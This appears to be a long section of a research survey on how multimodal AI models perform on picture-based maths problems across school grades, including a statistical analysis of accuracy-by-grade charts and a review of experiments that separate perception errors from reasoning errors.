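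GPT-4o's reading accuracy rose 8.4 points from the lowest grade band to the highest, but the two bands have only 120 and 150 problems, so the margin of error for that gap is about ±12 points. Claude-3 Opus gained about 6 points and GPT-4v about 4, while Claude-3 Sonnet lost 2. Only Google's two models gained more than the margin, with Gemini-Pro up 15.5 points and Gemini-Flash up 17.5. But Gemini-Flash's two runs differed a lot on the papers for grades 9 and 10.

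Accuracy also changes unevenly with grade. Five of the models scored lowest on the papers for grades 5 and 6, so a model can appear to improve or get worse with grade depending on where the chart starts. Claude-3 Sonnet fell from 52% to 50% over the whole range but rose from 39% to 50% between grades 5–6 and grades 11–12. The shared dip may come from a few awkward problems in the papers for grades 5 and 6.

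The published average for Claude-3 Sonnet, 49.7%, is probably a copying error, because it is the same as the model's score for grades 11 and 12. Its scores for the six grade bands average about 46%, which is still the highest of the six models.

The open models in the study scored between 5% and 25% in every band, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Their accuracy shows no meaningful trend across bands, because a model that guesses does equally well on any test with five options per question. In the four-country Kangaroo study, Igualde-Sáez and colleagues saw similar behaviour in the Pixtral and Llama models, which often used rules of thumb or chose at random when their working did not match any option.

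### What the falling share of pictures does

The models of 2024 were far worse at problems with pictures (figure-based items) than at text-only ones, so the falling share of pictures in papers for older pupils could by itself raise their scores. A model's score on a paper is

score = s × F + (1 − s) × T,

where s is the share of figure-based items, F is the model's accuracy on them and T is its accuracy on text-only items.

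The table applies this to GPT-4o. The counts are calculated from the percentages Cherian and colleagues published. The scores differ slightly from those above because they are based on the replies the researchers checked by hand. The last column is the score GPT-4o would get if half of every test paper were figure-based.

| Grades | Figure-based share | Correct, figure-based | Correct, text-only | Score | Score at equal shares |
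|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 89% | 39 of 107 (36.4%) | 12 of 13 (92.3%) | 42.5% | 64.4% |
| 3–4 | 85% | 31 of 102 (30.4%) | 13 of 18 (72.2%) | 36.7% | 51.3% |
| 5–6 | 83% | 39 of 124 (31.5%) | 15 of 26 (57.7%) | 36.0% | 44.6% |
| 7–8 | 65% | 37 of 97 (38.1%) | 33 of 53 (62.3%) | 46.7% | 50.2% |
| 9–10 | 52% | 25 of 78 (32.1%) | 40 of 72 (55.6%) | 43.3% | 43.8% |
| 11–12 | 49% | 24 of 73 (32.9%) | 51 of 77 (66.2%) | 50.0% | 49.6% |

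With equal shares of the two kinds of item, GPT-4o's score falls from 64.4% in grades 1 and 2 to 49.6% in grades 11 and 12, so the reversed gradient disappears. The size of the fall depends on the mix, but any fixed mix would show one, because GPT-4o did better in grades 1 and 2 on both kinds of item. The reversed gradient is an example of Simpson's paradox: a model can score higher on each kind of item in one group and still have a lower total there, because that group has more of the kind on which it scores lower.

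The change in score can also be split into three parts. The first is the effect of the changing share, which is the difference in s between the two bands multiplied by the average gap between T and F. The other two are the changes in F and T, each weighted by its average share. For GPT-4o, the share of figure-based items fell by 40.5 points and the average gap was 44.6 points, so the smaller share alone added 0.405 × 44.6 = 18.1 points. The table gives the results, in percentage points, for the three models with a published breakdown.

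| Model | Total change, grades 1–2 to 11–12 | From fewer figure-based items | From accuracy on figure-based items | From accuracy on text-only items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +7.5 | +18.1 | −2.5 | −8.1 |
| Gemini-Pro | +15.5 | +18.1 | 0.0 | −2.5 |
| Claude-3 Sonnet | −5.0 | +17.5 | −10.8 | −11.7 |

Gemini-Pro had one of the two clear rises in accuracy by grade in SMART-840, but only because a smaller share of the questions in higher grades have pictures. Its accuracy on questions with pictures stayed at chance level, between 19.6% and 21.8%, in all six grade bands, so it apparently could not use the pictures at any grade.

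The reweighting is least reliable in grades 1 and 2, where only 13 text-only items count for half the score at equal shares. GPT-4o solved 12 of them (92%, with a 95% interval of 67% to 99%). If it had solved 8, its reweighted score would have been the same in the lowest band and the highest. Pooling neighbouring bands gives a more reliable comparison. On text-only items, GPT-4o solved 25 of 31 (81%) in grades 1 to 4 and 91 of 149 (61%) in grades 9 to 12. On figure-based items, it solved 33% and 32%. Children in grade 2 did slightly worse on text-only items than on figure-based ones (64.5% against 68.0%), so the text-only items for young children were not unusually easy for the children themselves.

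OpenAI's o1-preview could not read images, so it was tested only on the text-only items. It solved all 31 in grades 1 to 4 and between 85% and 92% in the later bands. Its accuracy dipped in grades 5–6 and 9–10, although Cherian and colleagues describe the dips as being on problems for younger pupils.

Even with the composition effect removed, GPT-4o's accuracy falls much less across the grades than it would if problems got harder for it as they do for children. On the rough scale built from the American children's results, the average problem for grades 11 and 12 is about 2.4 logits harder than the average problem for grades 1 and 2. A solver that scores 64.4% on five-option problems for grades 1 and 2 knows about 55.5% of the answers, or 0.22 logits, if it guesses the rest. Subtracting 2.4 logits gives −2.18, or about 10% of the answers known, and lucky guesses raise the expected score for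 grades 11 and 12 to about 28%. GPT-4o scored 49.6%. The scale rests on assumptions about who enters the contest, but they would have to be badly wrong to explain a difference of 20 points.

### M3Kang: a rise on the pictures themselves

M3Kang's results come from newer models. In English, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 76.4% overall, Claude 4 Sonnet 67.1%, the open model Kimi-VL-Thinking 50.5% and GPT-4o 43.7%. M3Kang's eight levels start at about SMART-840's grades 5 and 6, so it includes no problems for six- to nine-year-olds.

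Torres-Camps and colleagues plotted each model's accuracy by level for all problems, and separately for text-only and figure-based problems. Accuracy tended to rise with level over the whole set. It tended to fall on text-only problems, as one would expect of a pupil, but rose for most models on figure-based problems, most consistently for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The lower levels of M3Kang have a larger share of figure-based problems, and every model that beat guessing did worse on those than on text-only problems at every level. This changing mix helps overall accuracy rise with level, as in SMART-840. The mix cannot explain a rise within the figure-based problems alone, so such a rise is the best evidence that something else also contributes to the reversed gradient.

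The researchers measured the trend with a rank correlation between level and accuracy for each model, which is 1 if accuracy rises at every level, however small the gains. A model that gained half a point per level, 3.5 points in all, would get 1. With eight levels, the correlation for a single model has to reach about 0.74 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Agreement between models adds little evidence, since they were all tested on the same problems. Each level has about 116 figure-based problems on average, so a model with 60% accuracy has a margin of error of about ±9 points at each level and ±13 points for the gap between two levels.

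M3Kang removes shared problems from the upper levels, which makes the rise in accuracy more credible. If models found the same problems easy as pupils do, this removal would lower accuracy at those levels.

The two datasets show different grade trends on figure-based items. In SMART-840, over the grades that M3Kang also covers, GPT-4o's accuracy on these items was 31.5% in grades 5–6 and 32.9% in grades 11–12. Gemini-Pro stayed at chance, and Claude-3 Sonnet fell from 35.5% to 30.1%. The difference may come from M3Kang's newer models, because a model has to be well above chance before its accuracy can vary with grade, and Gemini 2.5 Pro is far above it. The inputs could matter too, since M3Kang's models get the whole problem as an image as well as the question as text. Running Gemini 2.5 Pro on SMART-840 would show whether the model or the dataset explains the difference, and would add results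 for the four lowest grades.

### Kangaroo 2025

MathArena's 168 problems from the 2025 contest fall into six grade groups, but Dekoninck and colleagues publish only one overall score per model. The newest model listed, GPT-5.5 from April 2026, scored 94.9%. GPT-5.4 scored 92.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 89.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 72.3%. Readers can compute scores by grade from the models' answers, which the project publishes. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MathArena*, a catalogue page for the platform's data, lists 1,734 items, some with images, and states that responses to individual items are available.

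For the best models, this calculation would show little. Suppose the groups have the contest's usual sizes, two of 24 problems and four of 30, and GPT-5.5's eight or nine mistakes per run are equally likely to fall on any problem. A group of 24 would have a perfect score in 28% of runs, and a group of 30 would have three or more mistakes in about 20% of runs. Chance alone could therefore easily produce scores of 100% for one grade group and 90% for another. Averaging each model's four runs would not remove this noise.

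Claude Opus 4.6 missed about 46 problems per run, or nearly eight per group. A pattern is easier to detect with more errors, so its answers are probably the most useful in the list for studying how accuracy varies with grade.

High scores also shrink the accuracy gap between grades. Suppose two groups of problems differ in difficulty by one logit. A model that scores 50% on the harder group will score 73% on the easier one, while a model that scores 95% on the harder group will score 98% on the easier one. A flat line near the top of the chart can therefore reflect the same difference in difficulty as an older model's steep line.

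### Ages in MathGames, and the curriculum sets

Accuracy on contest problems can also fall as the intended age rises. In MathGames, NuminaMath-7B did worse on text-only problems for adults over 25 than on those for ages 8 to 10, with or without Python. SMART-840 and M3Kang also found that models did worse, on the whole, on text-only problems for older solvers. Neighbouring age groups in MathGames share many problems, so comparing the youngest group with the oldest is more informative than comparing neighbouring groups.

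MM-MATH and CMMaTH follow the school curriculum, so accuracy should be more likely to fall with grade. Every item in both sets has a picture, so a changing share of text-only items cannot raise accuracy in higher grades the way it did in SMART-840.

Differences in question format and picture type between grades can also affect the accuracy trend. CMMaTH has both multiple-choice and free-form questions. If 60% of the questions at one stage and 20% at another had four options, guessing alone would give 15% accuracy at the first and 5% at the second. A model with the same knowledge at both stages would then seem up to ten points worse at the second. Pictures also change, from shapes and simple charts in primary school to coordinate diagrams in analytic geometry.

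Sample sizes also differ. For a score of 50%, MM-MATH's margin of error is about ±4 points in grade 7 and ±2 points in grades 8 and 9. CMMaTH has only about 133 questions for each primary grade, which gives a margin of about ±8 points, so its primary scores are much less precise than its senior secondary scores.

Lower accuracy at higher grades in these sets would be weak evidence that school maths gets harder for models in the same order as it does for pupils. Senior secondary problems usually have more steps and more notation in their diagrams than primary ones, and either could lead a model to a wrong answer even if the concepts themselves weren't the difficulty.

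### Why problems for young children might be harder

The composition of SMART-840 explains the rise in its totals, but not why models do so badly on problems with pictures for young children, or why newer models do better at higher levels on problems with pictures in M3Kang. Researchers have offered several explanations.

Torres-Camps and colleagues looked through the figure-based problems and found that those at lower levels mostly test visual understanding. Problems at higher levels are more abstract, and the text tends to include the information in the picture, so strong models can often reason from the text without the picture.

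In the first problem on the 2020 paper for grades 1 and 2, a kangaroo goes up 3 steps of a staircase each time a rabbit goes down 2, and the child has to find the step where they meet. The arithmetic is simple, but the starting positions have to be read from the drawing. GPT-4o, GPT-4v, Claude-3 Opus and XGen-MM all put the kangaroo on step 1 and the rabbit on step 10. This makes the problem impossible, because the animals are on steps 4 and 8 after one move and steps 7 and 6 after two. The correct answer, step 6, fits a kangaroo that starts one step lower, on the ground, since its moves take it to steps 3 and 6 while the rabbit goes to 8 and 6.

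In a similar puzzle for grades 3 and 4, four of the five keys can be cut into three figures of five squares each, so those four must each have exactly 15 squares. Claude-3 Opus counted 7, 9, 5, 8 and 10 squares in the five keys. Gemini-Pro counted 16 squares in one of those four keys and so rejected it.

There are exceptions at the upper levels. One M3Kang problem from level 6, the second highest, is about a closed path that Leo has drawn on a box. The solver must decide which of five unfolded boxes cannot be Leo's, and all the information is in the drawings. The explanation depends on how common such problems are at each level, but Torres-Camps and colleagues based their conclusion on reading through problems and did not count them. The direct test is to remove the pictures and see at which levels the scores drop. That test belongs with the experiments on seeing and reasoning.

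The SMART-840 results give this explanation little support. If the pictures in problems for older pupils were easy to do without, GPT-4o should have done better on those problems, but it did not. GPT-4o may have been too weak at reasoning to work from the text instead, which would fit the finding that the trend in M3Kang was most consistent for the strongest model.

Dekoninck and colleagues found that models often make mistakes on Kangaroo problems that call for reasoning directly with the image. They suggest that models, which learn mostly from text, describe the picture in words even where a person would simply look. GPT-4o's answer to the key puzzle seems to fit this explanation. It lists regions, such as a top left block with "4 connected, 1 extra", without checking the shapes against the drawing.

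The same researchers report a gap between contests that resembles the reversed gradient. GPT-5.5 scored 97% on both AIME and HMMT, which are for very strong high-school students, and 94.9% on the Kangaroo, which is much easier for people. AIME and HMMT do not test visual reasoning, though, so this comparison has the same composition effect as SMART-840. It shows that the model is weaker on problems with pictures, but not that it is especially weak on pictures for young children.

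**Training data may favour harder contests.** Cherian and colleagues suggest that models do well on problems that resemble their training data, which may contain more Olympiad problems than puzzles in the style of grades 1 and 2, though they do not fully know what the data contain. Torres-Camps and colleagues note that modern models often train on Olympiad-style geometry.

If models had seen too little maths for young children, they should also struggle with the written problems for grades 1 to 4, but o1-preview solved all of those. The training data may still contain too few picture puzzles for young children, such as mazes, jigsaws and cut-up shapes, compared with labelled triangles and circles. A developer could check this by counting both kinds in its training data. Outsiders could write new puzzles of both kinds that are equally hard for the same group of people, and see which kind models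 do better on.

Geometry and logic make up 85% of M3Kang's figure-based problems but only 38% of its text-only ones, and models did worst on these two topics. Part of their apparent weakness on pictures could therefore be a weakness in geometry and logic. Torres-Camps and colleagues found that topic does not explain all of it, because within each of the two topics models did clearly better on problems without a figure.

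They did not combine this breakdown with the levels, so it is unclear whether the rise on figure-based problems holds within one topic. The rise could come from a change in the mix of topics, for example if the upper levels had fewer spatial logic puzzles and more calculations with angles and lengths. The dataset is too small to check every combination of topic and level, since 932 figure-based problems spread over eight levels and five topics leave about 23 in each. Geometry alone has 513, or about 64 per level, which would be enough to show a large trend.

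Setters give each problem points according to how hard they think it is. Cherian and colleagues correlated these points with whether a model solved the problem, so that a positive value means more success on the problems that setters thought easier. In grades 1 to 6, the correlations for GPT-4o, Gemini-Pro and Claude-3 were all between −0.10 and 0.05. In grades 11 and 12, they were 0.15, 0.30 and 0.30. Each grade band had 120 to 150 problems, so values below about 0.16 could be due to chance, and the difference is clear for only two of the three models.

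The setters' judgement of difficulty thus helped to predict the models' success on the oldest pupils' papers but not on the youngest pupils'. This would be expected if models fail the younger pupils' problems because of details in the drawings that the setters did not consider difficult. Gemini-Pro, however, was guessing on the figure-based items, which make up more than 80% of the papers up to grade 6, so the setters' judgement could not predict its success on them. In M3Kang, the corresponding correlations show no consistent pattern, but they are based on about 14 problems per level.

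The changing share of pictures has the best evidence and fully accounts for the rise in SMART-840. The idea that pictures in the early grades need more careful viewing has good examples and one supporting trend, from M3Kang. The explanation based on training data is the least tested.

### A checklist for accuracy-by-grade charts

The following checks apply to any chart of accuracy by grade, including charts for newer models. Most need only the number of items per grade and a breakdown by item type.

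- Count the separate papers, not the bars.
- Work out the margin of error for the gap between the two ends, not only for each bar.
- Find the chance level at each grade. If the answer format changes with grade, correct each grade separately. Ignore the slope of any model that is close to guessing, and ask how many of its answers the scoring program could not read.
- Look for the share of figure-based items at each grade. If the chart comes with accuracy for both kinds, recompute the scores with one fixed mix, and check how many items the smallest cell contains.
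- Ask whether the topics change with grade, since a shift from spatial puzzles to algebra can look like an effect of age.
- Read the whole line. A dip in the middle, or a different starting grade, can change the direction of the trend.
- Look for a second year of papers, which is better evidence than a second model.
- Check whether the builders kept or removed problems that several ages share.
- Near 100%, compare the number of mistakes instead of the percentages, and check the answer key.
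- Ask whether pupils of different ages have answered common items. If not, the distance between grades on the horizontal axis rests on the setters' judgement.

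## Testing whether errors come from seeing or from reasoning

A model that gets a picture problem wrong may have misread the drawing or reasoned badly from a correct reading, and it is rarely possible to tell which from the final answer. In the jigsaw problem, GPT-4o listed the digits and the plus sign correctly but wrongly chose 18. A marker could call this a reasoning error because GPT-4o read every symbol correctly, or a seeing error because it ignored the shapes that determine where each digit goes.

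*A Survey of Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning* divides solving a visual maths problem into three stages. Perception recovers facts from the picture, such as which lines meet or what scale an axis has. Alignment ties those facts to the words of the question, for example by matching "the shorter side" to a particular line. Reasoning then does the arithmetic and logic. Most tests have no separate category for alignment, so two studies can classify the same mistake differently.

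### Comparing problems with and without figures

The easiest method uses results that a benchmark already has. Torres-Camps and colleagues did this for M3Kang, where every model that beat guessing was better at text-only items, while the pupils who sat the 2024 papers were better at figure-based ones. The pupils' results make it seem unlikely that the models did worse on figure-based items only because setters attach figures to harder problems.

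In the four-country Kangaroo set, Igualde-Sáez and colleagues found that Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 45.4% of the problems with images and 75.9% of those without. GPT-4o scored 40.2% and 65.3%, and the open model Qwen-VL 2.5 72B scored 43.5% and 70.6%. Llama 3.2 90B scored almost the same on both, at 15.0% and 16.5%. The researchers treat such small gaps as a sign that models make little use of diagrams, but Llama scored below chance on both kinds of problem, so its small gap is not evidence of how well it interprets diagrams.

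This method compares scores on different questions. Figure-based Kangaroo questions are mostly geometry and logic puzzles, and many require spatial reasoning as well as reading the figure accurately. The gap in scores therefore shows that models have trouble with this kind of problem, but either poor perception or poor reasoning could cause it.

### Taking the picture away

Testing a model on the same problem with and without its picture keeps the mathematics fixed. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) ran an early and thorough version of this experiment in *MathVerse*. They collected 2,612 geometry and function problems at about high-school level and sorted the wording into three kinds of information. Descriptions repeat what anyone can see in the diagram, such as a triangle inside a circle. Properties are relations that a careful viewer could work out, such as two lines being parallel. Conditions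 are measurements, such as an angle of 45 degrees.

Annotators then wrote six versions of every problem, moving information out of the text and into the diagram. The table gives the percentage of correct final answers for GPT-4V, an early OpenAI vision model, and for college students.

| Version | Information in the text | Diagram | GPT-4V | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-dominant | Descriptions, properties, conditions | Original | 54.7 | 71.2 |
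| Text-lite | Properties, conditions | Original | 41.4 | 70.9 |
| Text-only | Descriptions, properties, conditions | None | 48.7 | 41.7 |
| Vision-intensive | Conditions | Original | 34.9 | 61.4 |
| Vision-dominant | Properties | Measurements added | 34.4 | 68.3 |
| Vision-only | Almost none | Whole problem drawn in | 31.6 | 66.7 |

Deleting the written descriptions of the diagram lowered GPT-4V's score by 13.3 points and the students' by 0.3. Deleting the diagram lowered GPT-4V's score by 6.0 points and the students' by 29.5. GPT-4V therefore benefited more from the descriptions than from the diagram, while the students benefited more from the diagram. Moving the measurements from the text into the diagram (from text-lite to vision-dominant) lowered GPT-4V's score by 7.0 points and the students' by 2.6.

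Zhang and colleagues also reported that some models score over five points higher without the diagram, and later papers often repeat this. The gain is in a score that gives credit for intermediate steps. The two models they name gave fewer correct final answers without the diagram. Qwen-VL-Max fell from 30.7% to 28.9%, and InternLM-XComposer2 from 22.3% to 16.5%. The step score may have risen because a solution written without a diagram contains no steps that read the diagram, so a grader has fewer steps to mark wrong.

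Removing a picture is most informative when the problem cannot be solved without it. In *Seeing Is Solving*, Croteau and Heffernan started with 541 illustrated problems for grades 6 to 8 from Illustrative Mathematics, an American curriculum, and kept the 376 whose figures contain information missing from the text. A second rater checked 153 of the labels for whether the figure was required and agreed with the first rater on 88% of them. Six models then tried each problem three times with the figure and three times without it. In the table, a model solves a problem if at least two of its three runs are correct. The other columns show percentages of runs.

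| Model | Solved, with figure | Refused, with figure | Refused, without figure | Correct, without figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 42.6 | 15.6 | 97.7 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 35.4 | 13.3 | 96.8 | 0.9 |
| Grok 2 Vision | 34.0 | 6.7 | 95.4 | 1.6 |
| Grok 4 | 40.2 | 31.7 | 98.9 | 0.9 |
| o3 | 52.4 | 19.1 | 97.6 | 1.5 |
| o4-mini | 57.7 | 10.7 | 96.1 | 2.7 |

The models almost always detected that the figure was missing. Their replies had to include a field stating whether the problem was solvable, which made refusing easy. A prompt that required one of five options would probably get more guesses.

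Without a figure, the six models gave only 198 answers, of which 101 were correct. Croteau and Heffernan call the correct ones "lucky", but blind guesses at a number or an expression would not be right half the time. Some of the problems probably allow a natural assumption, such as equal parts in a shape the text calls "divided". Others may have been in the models' training data, since the curriculum is freely available. A correct answer without the picture can therefore come from memory, a guess or text that makes the picture unnecessary, and these cannot be separated in this experiment.

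Refusals also affect scores when models are given the figure. Grok 4 declined to answer in almost a third of these runs. When it did answer, it was right 59% of the time, compared with 66% for o3 and 43% for GPT-4o. The benchmark's usual scoring, which counts a refusal as a wrong answer, puts Grok 4 below GPT-4.1. A model that refuses despite having the figure may be unable to make out a detail, or may have no method for solving the problem.

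The models that reason at length before answering (Grok 4, o3 and o4-mini) solved 12.8 percentage points more of the items on average than the other three. The researchers' test found no reliable difference (p = 0.197), but with only six models it could not have reached the usual 0.05 threshold. It compares the real grouping with all 20 ways of splitting the models into two groups of three, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.10.

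Removing the picture lowers scores much less when the text already contains most of the same information. On the lower-secondary problems of MM-MATH, Sun and colleagues found that GPT-4o scored 31.8% with pictures and 27.6% without, while GPT-4V scored 23.1% and 20.4%. Pupils averaged about 80%. Sun and colleagues conclude that the models reason mainly from language. The drop would also be small if most of the problems the models can solve are fully stated in the text, with the picture as an aid.

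At university level, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *MathSight*, tested models on 661 problems with the original figure, a hand-drawn copy, a photograph and no figure. They report that Qwen3-VL scored 40.9%, 38.7% and 39.3% with the three kinds of image and 50.5% without any. They also describe testing a text-only model built on the same language model as Qwen3-VL. If the 50.5% comes from that model, part of the gap comes from comparing two different models. The benchmark also separates models poorly. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.1% with the original figures, only about three points more than a Qwen model with three billion parameters, so the grading or the problems may be flawed.

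Removing pictures could also test why accuracy rises with level on M3Kang's figure-based items. Torres-Camps and colleagues think that at higher levels the text often makes the figure unnecessary. If so, deleting the figures should hurt models a lot at low levels and only a little at high ones. The team did not run this test. It would require blanking out only the figure in each image, because removing the whole image would also remove the answer options.

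### Grading the steps

A written solution may show where a model first went wrong. Sun and colleagues gave GPT-4V the question, the diagram, a reference solution and the model's solution, and asked it to find the first error and classify it as misreading the diagram, faulty reasoning, miscalculation or misunderstanding the text. For example, a model that concludes that AD = AB because D is the midpoint of AB has made a reasoning error, while one that takes BF = BC to mean that BF is half of BC has misunderstood the text.

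Misread diagrams made up about 57% of the errors for each of the five commercial models. Reasoning errors made up about 40% overall, and misunderstood text under 2%. Misread diagrams were a smaller share of errors for the open model InternVL-4B-Chat, at 39.7%, but it made 636 reasoning errors compared with 480 for Gemini-Pro. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-4V misidentified about 9% of the errors. GPT-4V solves only 23% of these problems itself and misreads diagrams as often as the other commercial models, so it depends heavily on the reference solution when identifying errors.

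Classifying each failure by its first error also tends to overstate the share of perception errors, because a solver normally reads the diagram before reasoning about it. Suppose a model misreads half of all diagrams and, independently, makes a reasoning error on half of all problems, and that either mistake makes the answer wrong. Out of 100 problems it gets 75 wrong, and the first error is a misreading in 50 of these and a reasoning error in the other 25. The grader would attribute two thirds of the failures to perception, although the model makes both kinds of error equally often. The true share of reasoning errors in MM-MATH is therefore probably higher than 40%.

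Percentages of errors can also mislead when researchers compare two models. *ThinkWise* (2026) sorted 200 failures per model into types. After training meant to make a model use the picture better, the share of misreadings fell by 8.4% and the share of reasoning that drifts away from the image fell by 6.1%. The other types therefore made up a larger share of the fixed sample of 200 errors. The researchers point out that this does not mean the model reasons worse.

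MathVerse gives credit for steps instead of looking for one error. GPT-4 first picks out the key steps of a solution without seeing the question. GPT-4V then marks each step as right or wrong, and the score is

score = 0.7 × (share of steps that are correct) + 0.3 × (1 if the final answer is correct, otherwise 0).

A solution with four correct steps out of five and a wrong answer gets 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. A correct answer reached through entirely wrong steps gets 0.30. On the text-dominant version, 15.3% of GPT-4V's solutions had a correct answer but partly or entirely wrong reasoning, and ordinary scoring would miss these reasoning errors. The judge had trouble with graphs of functions, so Zhang and colleagues gave it extra written information for them.

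Croteau and Heffernan had human graders compare one successful and one failed solution to each of 83 problems, without showing them which models wrote the solutions. These were the problems on which one family of models, reasoning or non-reasoning, had at least one success in three runs and the other had none. On the 68 problems where only the reasoning models succeeded, 85% of the non-reasoning models' failed solutions contained a visual misreading, as did 22% of the reasoning models' successful solutions.

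These proportions describe items chosen because the families disagreed on them, so they do not carry over to all 376. The audit also had no category for solutions that read the figure correctly and then draw a false conclusion. Its three error types were visual misreading, a poor explanation or answer format, and refusal. It counted misjudging parallel lines or similar triangles as a misreading, although recognising similar triangles often takes reasoning. On the 15 items that two people coded, their agreement on the failed or successful non-reasoning solutions was moderate (0.58, where 1 is perfect).

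A misreading does not always cause a wrong answer. *CogFlow* (2026) describes a model that misread the coordinates of point A, along with two lines, but still solved the problem using points B and C. In the same work, training aimed at perception reduced reasoning errors more than perception errors. Because the two kinds of error are linked, counting them separately does not predict the effect of fixing one.

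### Tagging the skill

Another approach is to identify which visual operations are associated with failure, without analysing the models' solutions. For the Visual Reasoning Benchmark, Huti and colleagues tested 45 models on the 701 exam questions from Zambia and India. In January 2026, scores ranged from 23%, which is no better than guessing, to 78% for Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini 3 Pro scored 76%, and the best open model, Kimi-K2.5, scored 60%.

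Three markers tagged each question with the operations it involves, such as rotation or counting, and a tag counted if two of them agreed. A question could have several tags. The researchers then estimated how much a tag changes the chance of a correct answer for the same model, exam and question format.

| Skill | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Scaling (shapes growing or shrinking) | +5 |
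| Counting | +1.4 |
| Layering, reconfiguring shapes | about −3.5 |
| Shading and line type, shape and form | −4.5 |
| Rotation | −5 |
| Reflection | −5.8 |
| Folding | −9 |

These effects are averages over all 45 models, many of which scored close to chance. The average score on clean images was 13 points above chance, so the 9-point loss on folding removes about two thirds of that margin. The effect on a strong model could be larger.

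The top 15 models' scores also varied by question format, often by 10 to 25 points between a model's best and worst format. Most did best at continuing a row of figures and worst at matching a figure to the result of a process with several steps.

A tag shows what a question requires but not where the model went wrong. For example, an item might turn a flag with a small dot near one corner by 90 degrees and include the mirror image as a wrong option. A model may choose the mirror image because it missed the dot's position and couldn't tell the two options apart, or because it saw the dot but turned the flag the wrong way.

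The ranking may also reflect how hard the tasks are for children. Huti and colleagues cite research in which children aged 9 to 12 scored 73% to 81% on object recognition tasks and 55% to 72% on spatial visualisation tasks. They have no pupils' answers to their own items, so they cannot show that folding is harder for models than children's results would predict.

The good result for counting depends on what the questions ask solvers to count. Counting was among the six hardest abilities in *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of separate perceptual skills whose tested models include GPT-6 Astra. In an earlier round of that test, 61.8% of the counting items were not solved by any model, compared with 28.1% of the visual reasoning items. The effect of +1.4 in the exam questions means only that counting is a little easier than the other things those exams ask for, not that models count reliably.

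### Weak vision or weak spatial reasoning

One common explanation of these results is that models reason well enough but perceive the picture poorly. *BabyVision* (2026) argues for this using 388 questions on tasks that children aged 3 to 12 can do with little or no language, such as telling similar shapes apart or tracking something across a picture. It reports a consistent weakness in basic visual tasks, which existing tests seldom examine. The best model scored 49.7% and adults 94.1%, according to Huti and colleagues. Croteau and Heffernan also cite MATHEMETRIC (2026), a set of 1,609 questions on basic diagram reading. General-purpose models scored close to zero when they had to locate an element precisely, and tended to rely on the text instead.

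The second interpretation is that models recognise objects but lack the internal mechanisms to simulate folding, turning or reflecting them, which Huti and colleagues call a "spatial ceiling". They acknowledge that their benchmark cannot show whether a failure comes from logic or perception. They suggest asking models to explain their answers, or giving them Python for exact geometry.

Giving a model a correct description of the image in words can help distinguish the two explanations. The description should lead to the right answer if vision is the weak point, but should not help much if spatial reasoning is.

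*MentalBlackboard* (Yilmaz, Patel and colleagues, 2026) runs such a test with paper folding and hole punching. Suppose someone folds a sheet of four columns in half, left over right, and punches a hole through the fourth column. The unfolded sheet has holes in columns 4 and 1, because the fold sends column c to column 5 − c. A solver can work this out without a picture by applying the reflection. On prediction tasks stated in text, OpenAI's o3 scored highest, but got only 25%. Models also misapplied the symmetry even when they had predicted the unfolding steps correctly. On a related task that requires carrying over spatial data but no mental folding, o3 scored 71.6%.

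Poor vision cannot explain failures on a text problem, so this is good evidence that spatial reasoning was a weakness in models of 2025. Poor vision may still be an additional problem when the same puzzles come as drawings. Igualde-Sáez and colleagues saw errors that could have either cause, such as models treating stacked objects as if they all lay in one plane.

### Swapping in a better describer or a better reasoner

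*Perception or Reasoning?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) takes the questions a model gets wrong, repairs one ability at a time, and counts how many answers become right. To repair perception, a stronger model describes the image in detail without seeing the question. The original model then tries again, once from the description alone and once from the image and description together. To repair reasoning, the original model describes the image and the stronger model answers from that description. An error counts as a reasoning failure only if the stronger model can also solve the problem from the image.

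The test used Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6-Luna as the stronger models, with 200 questions sampled from each of 17 benchmarks. The table shows the results for three maths benchmarks. In each cell, the first number is the percentage of errors fixed by better perception, and the second is the percentage fixed by better reasoning. Some errors count in both.

| Model | MathVista | MathVerse | MATH-Vision |
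|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 24 / 9 | 21 / 34 | 22 / 43 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 15 / 6 | 20 / 29 | 32 / 30 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 22 / 8 | 19 / 21 | 27 / 39 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 18 / 9 | 19 / 23 | 41 / 34 |

Perception was a larger obstacle than reasoning for all four models on MathVista, although many people treat MathVista as a reasoning test. On MathVerse, which Zhang and colleagues built to test whether models see diagrams, better reasoning fixed more errors than better perception did. On MATH-Vision, which consists of competition problems, the larger obstacle depends on the model. The claim that models fail visual maths because they cannot see is therefore too general, even for one benchmark.

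Ratios published by Yang and colleagues imply that 74% to 82% of errors on MathVista were fixed by neither repair, compared with 62% to 70% on MathVerse and 44% to 58% on MATH-Vision. Most of MathVista's errors thus remain unexplained. Some may need both repairs at once, and others may be correct answers in the wrong form, because the scoring accepted only exact matches.

The comparison is also biased towards attributing errors to perception. The original model gets four new attempts at a problem, because there are two stronger models and two ways of using each description, and one success is enough. The reasoning repair gets only two attempts. A model that solves a problem half the time would succeed at least once in four attempts 94% of the time, even if the descriptions didn't help. Rerunning the original model four times without descriptions would show how many errors disappear by chance.

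Descriptions are also an imperfect substitute for pictures. Yang and colleagues found that models answer nearly as well from their own descriptions as from the image, with average losses of 0.1 to 3.4 points, but they pooled many benchmarks, including ones about charts and photographs. A paragraph can convey the labels on a triangle, but a maze or the outline of a jigsaw piece is hard to describe, and such puzzles are common in the Kangaroo papers for young children.

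A second experiment, *What Makes a Gavagai?* (November 2026), avoids loose descriptions by using pictures whose attributes the researchers know exactly. A model sees one example of an unknown concept and a few pictures that don't fit it, then classifies others. The researchers compared how 16 models did with perfect perception (a correct list of attributes in text) and with perfect reasoning. Reasoning was the larger obstacle for the Qwen3-VL models and the smaller Gemma 4 models. The largest Gemma 4 model gained slightly more from correct attributes (0.849 accuracy) than from perfect reasoning (0.793).

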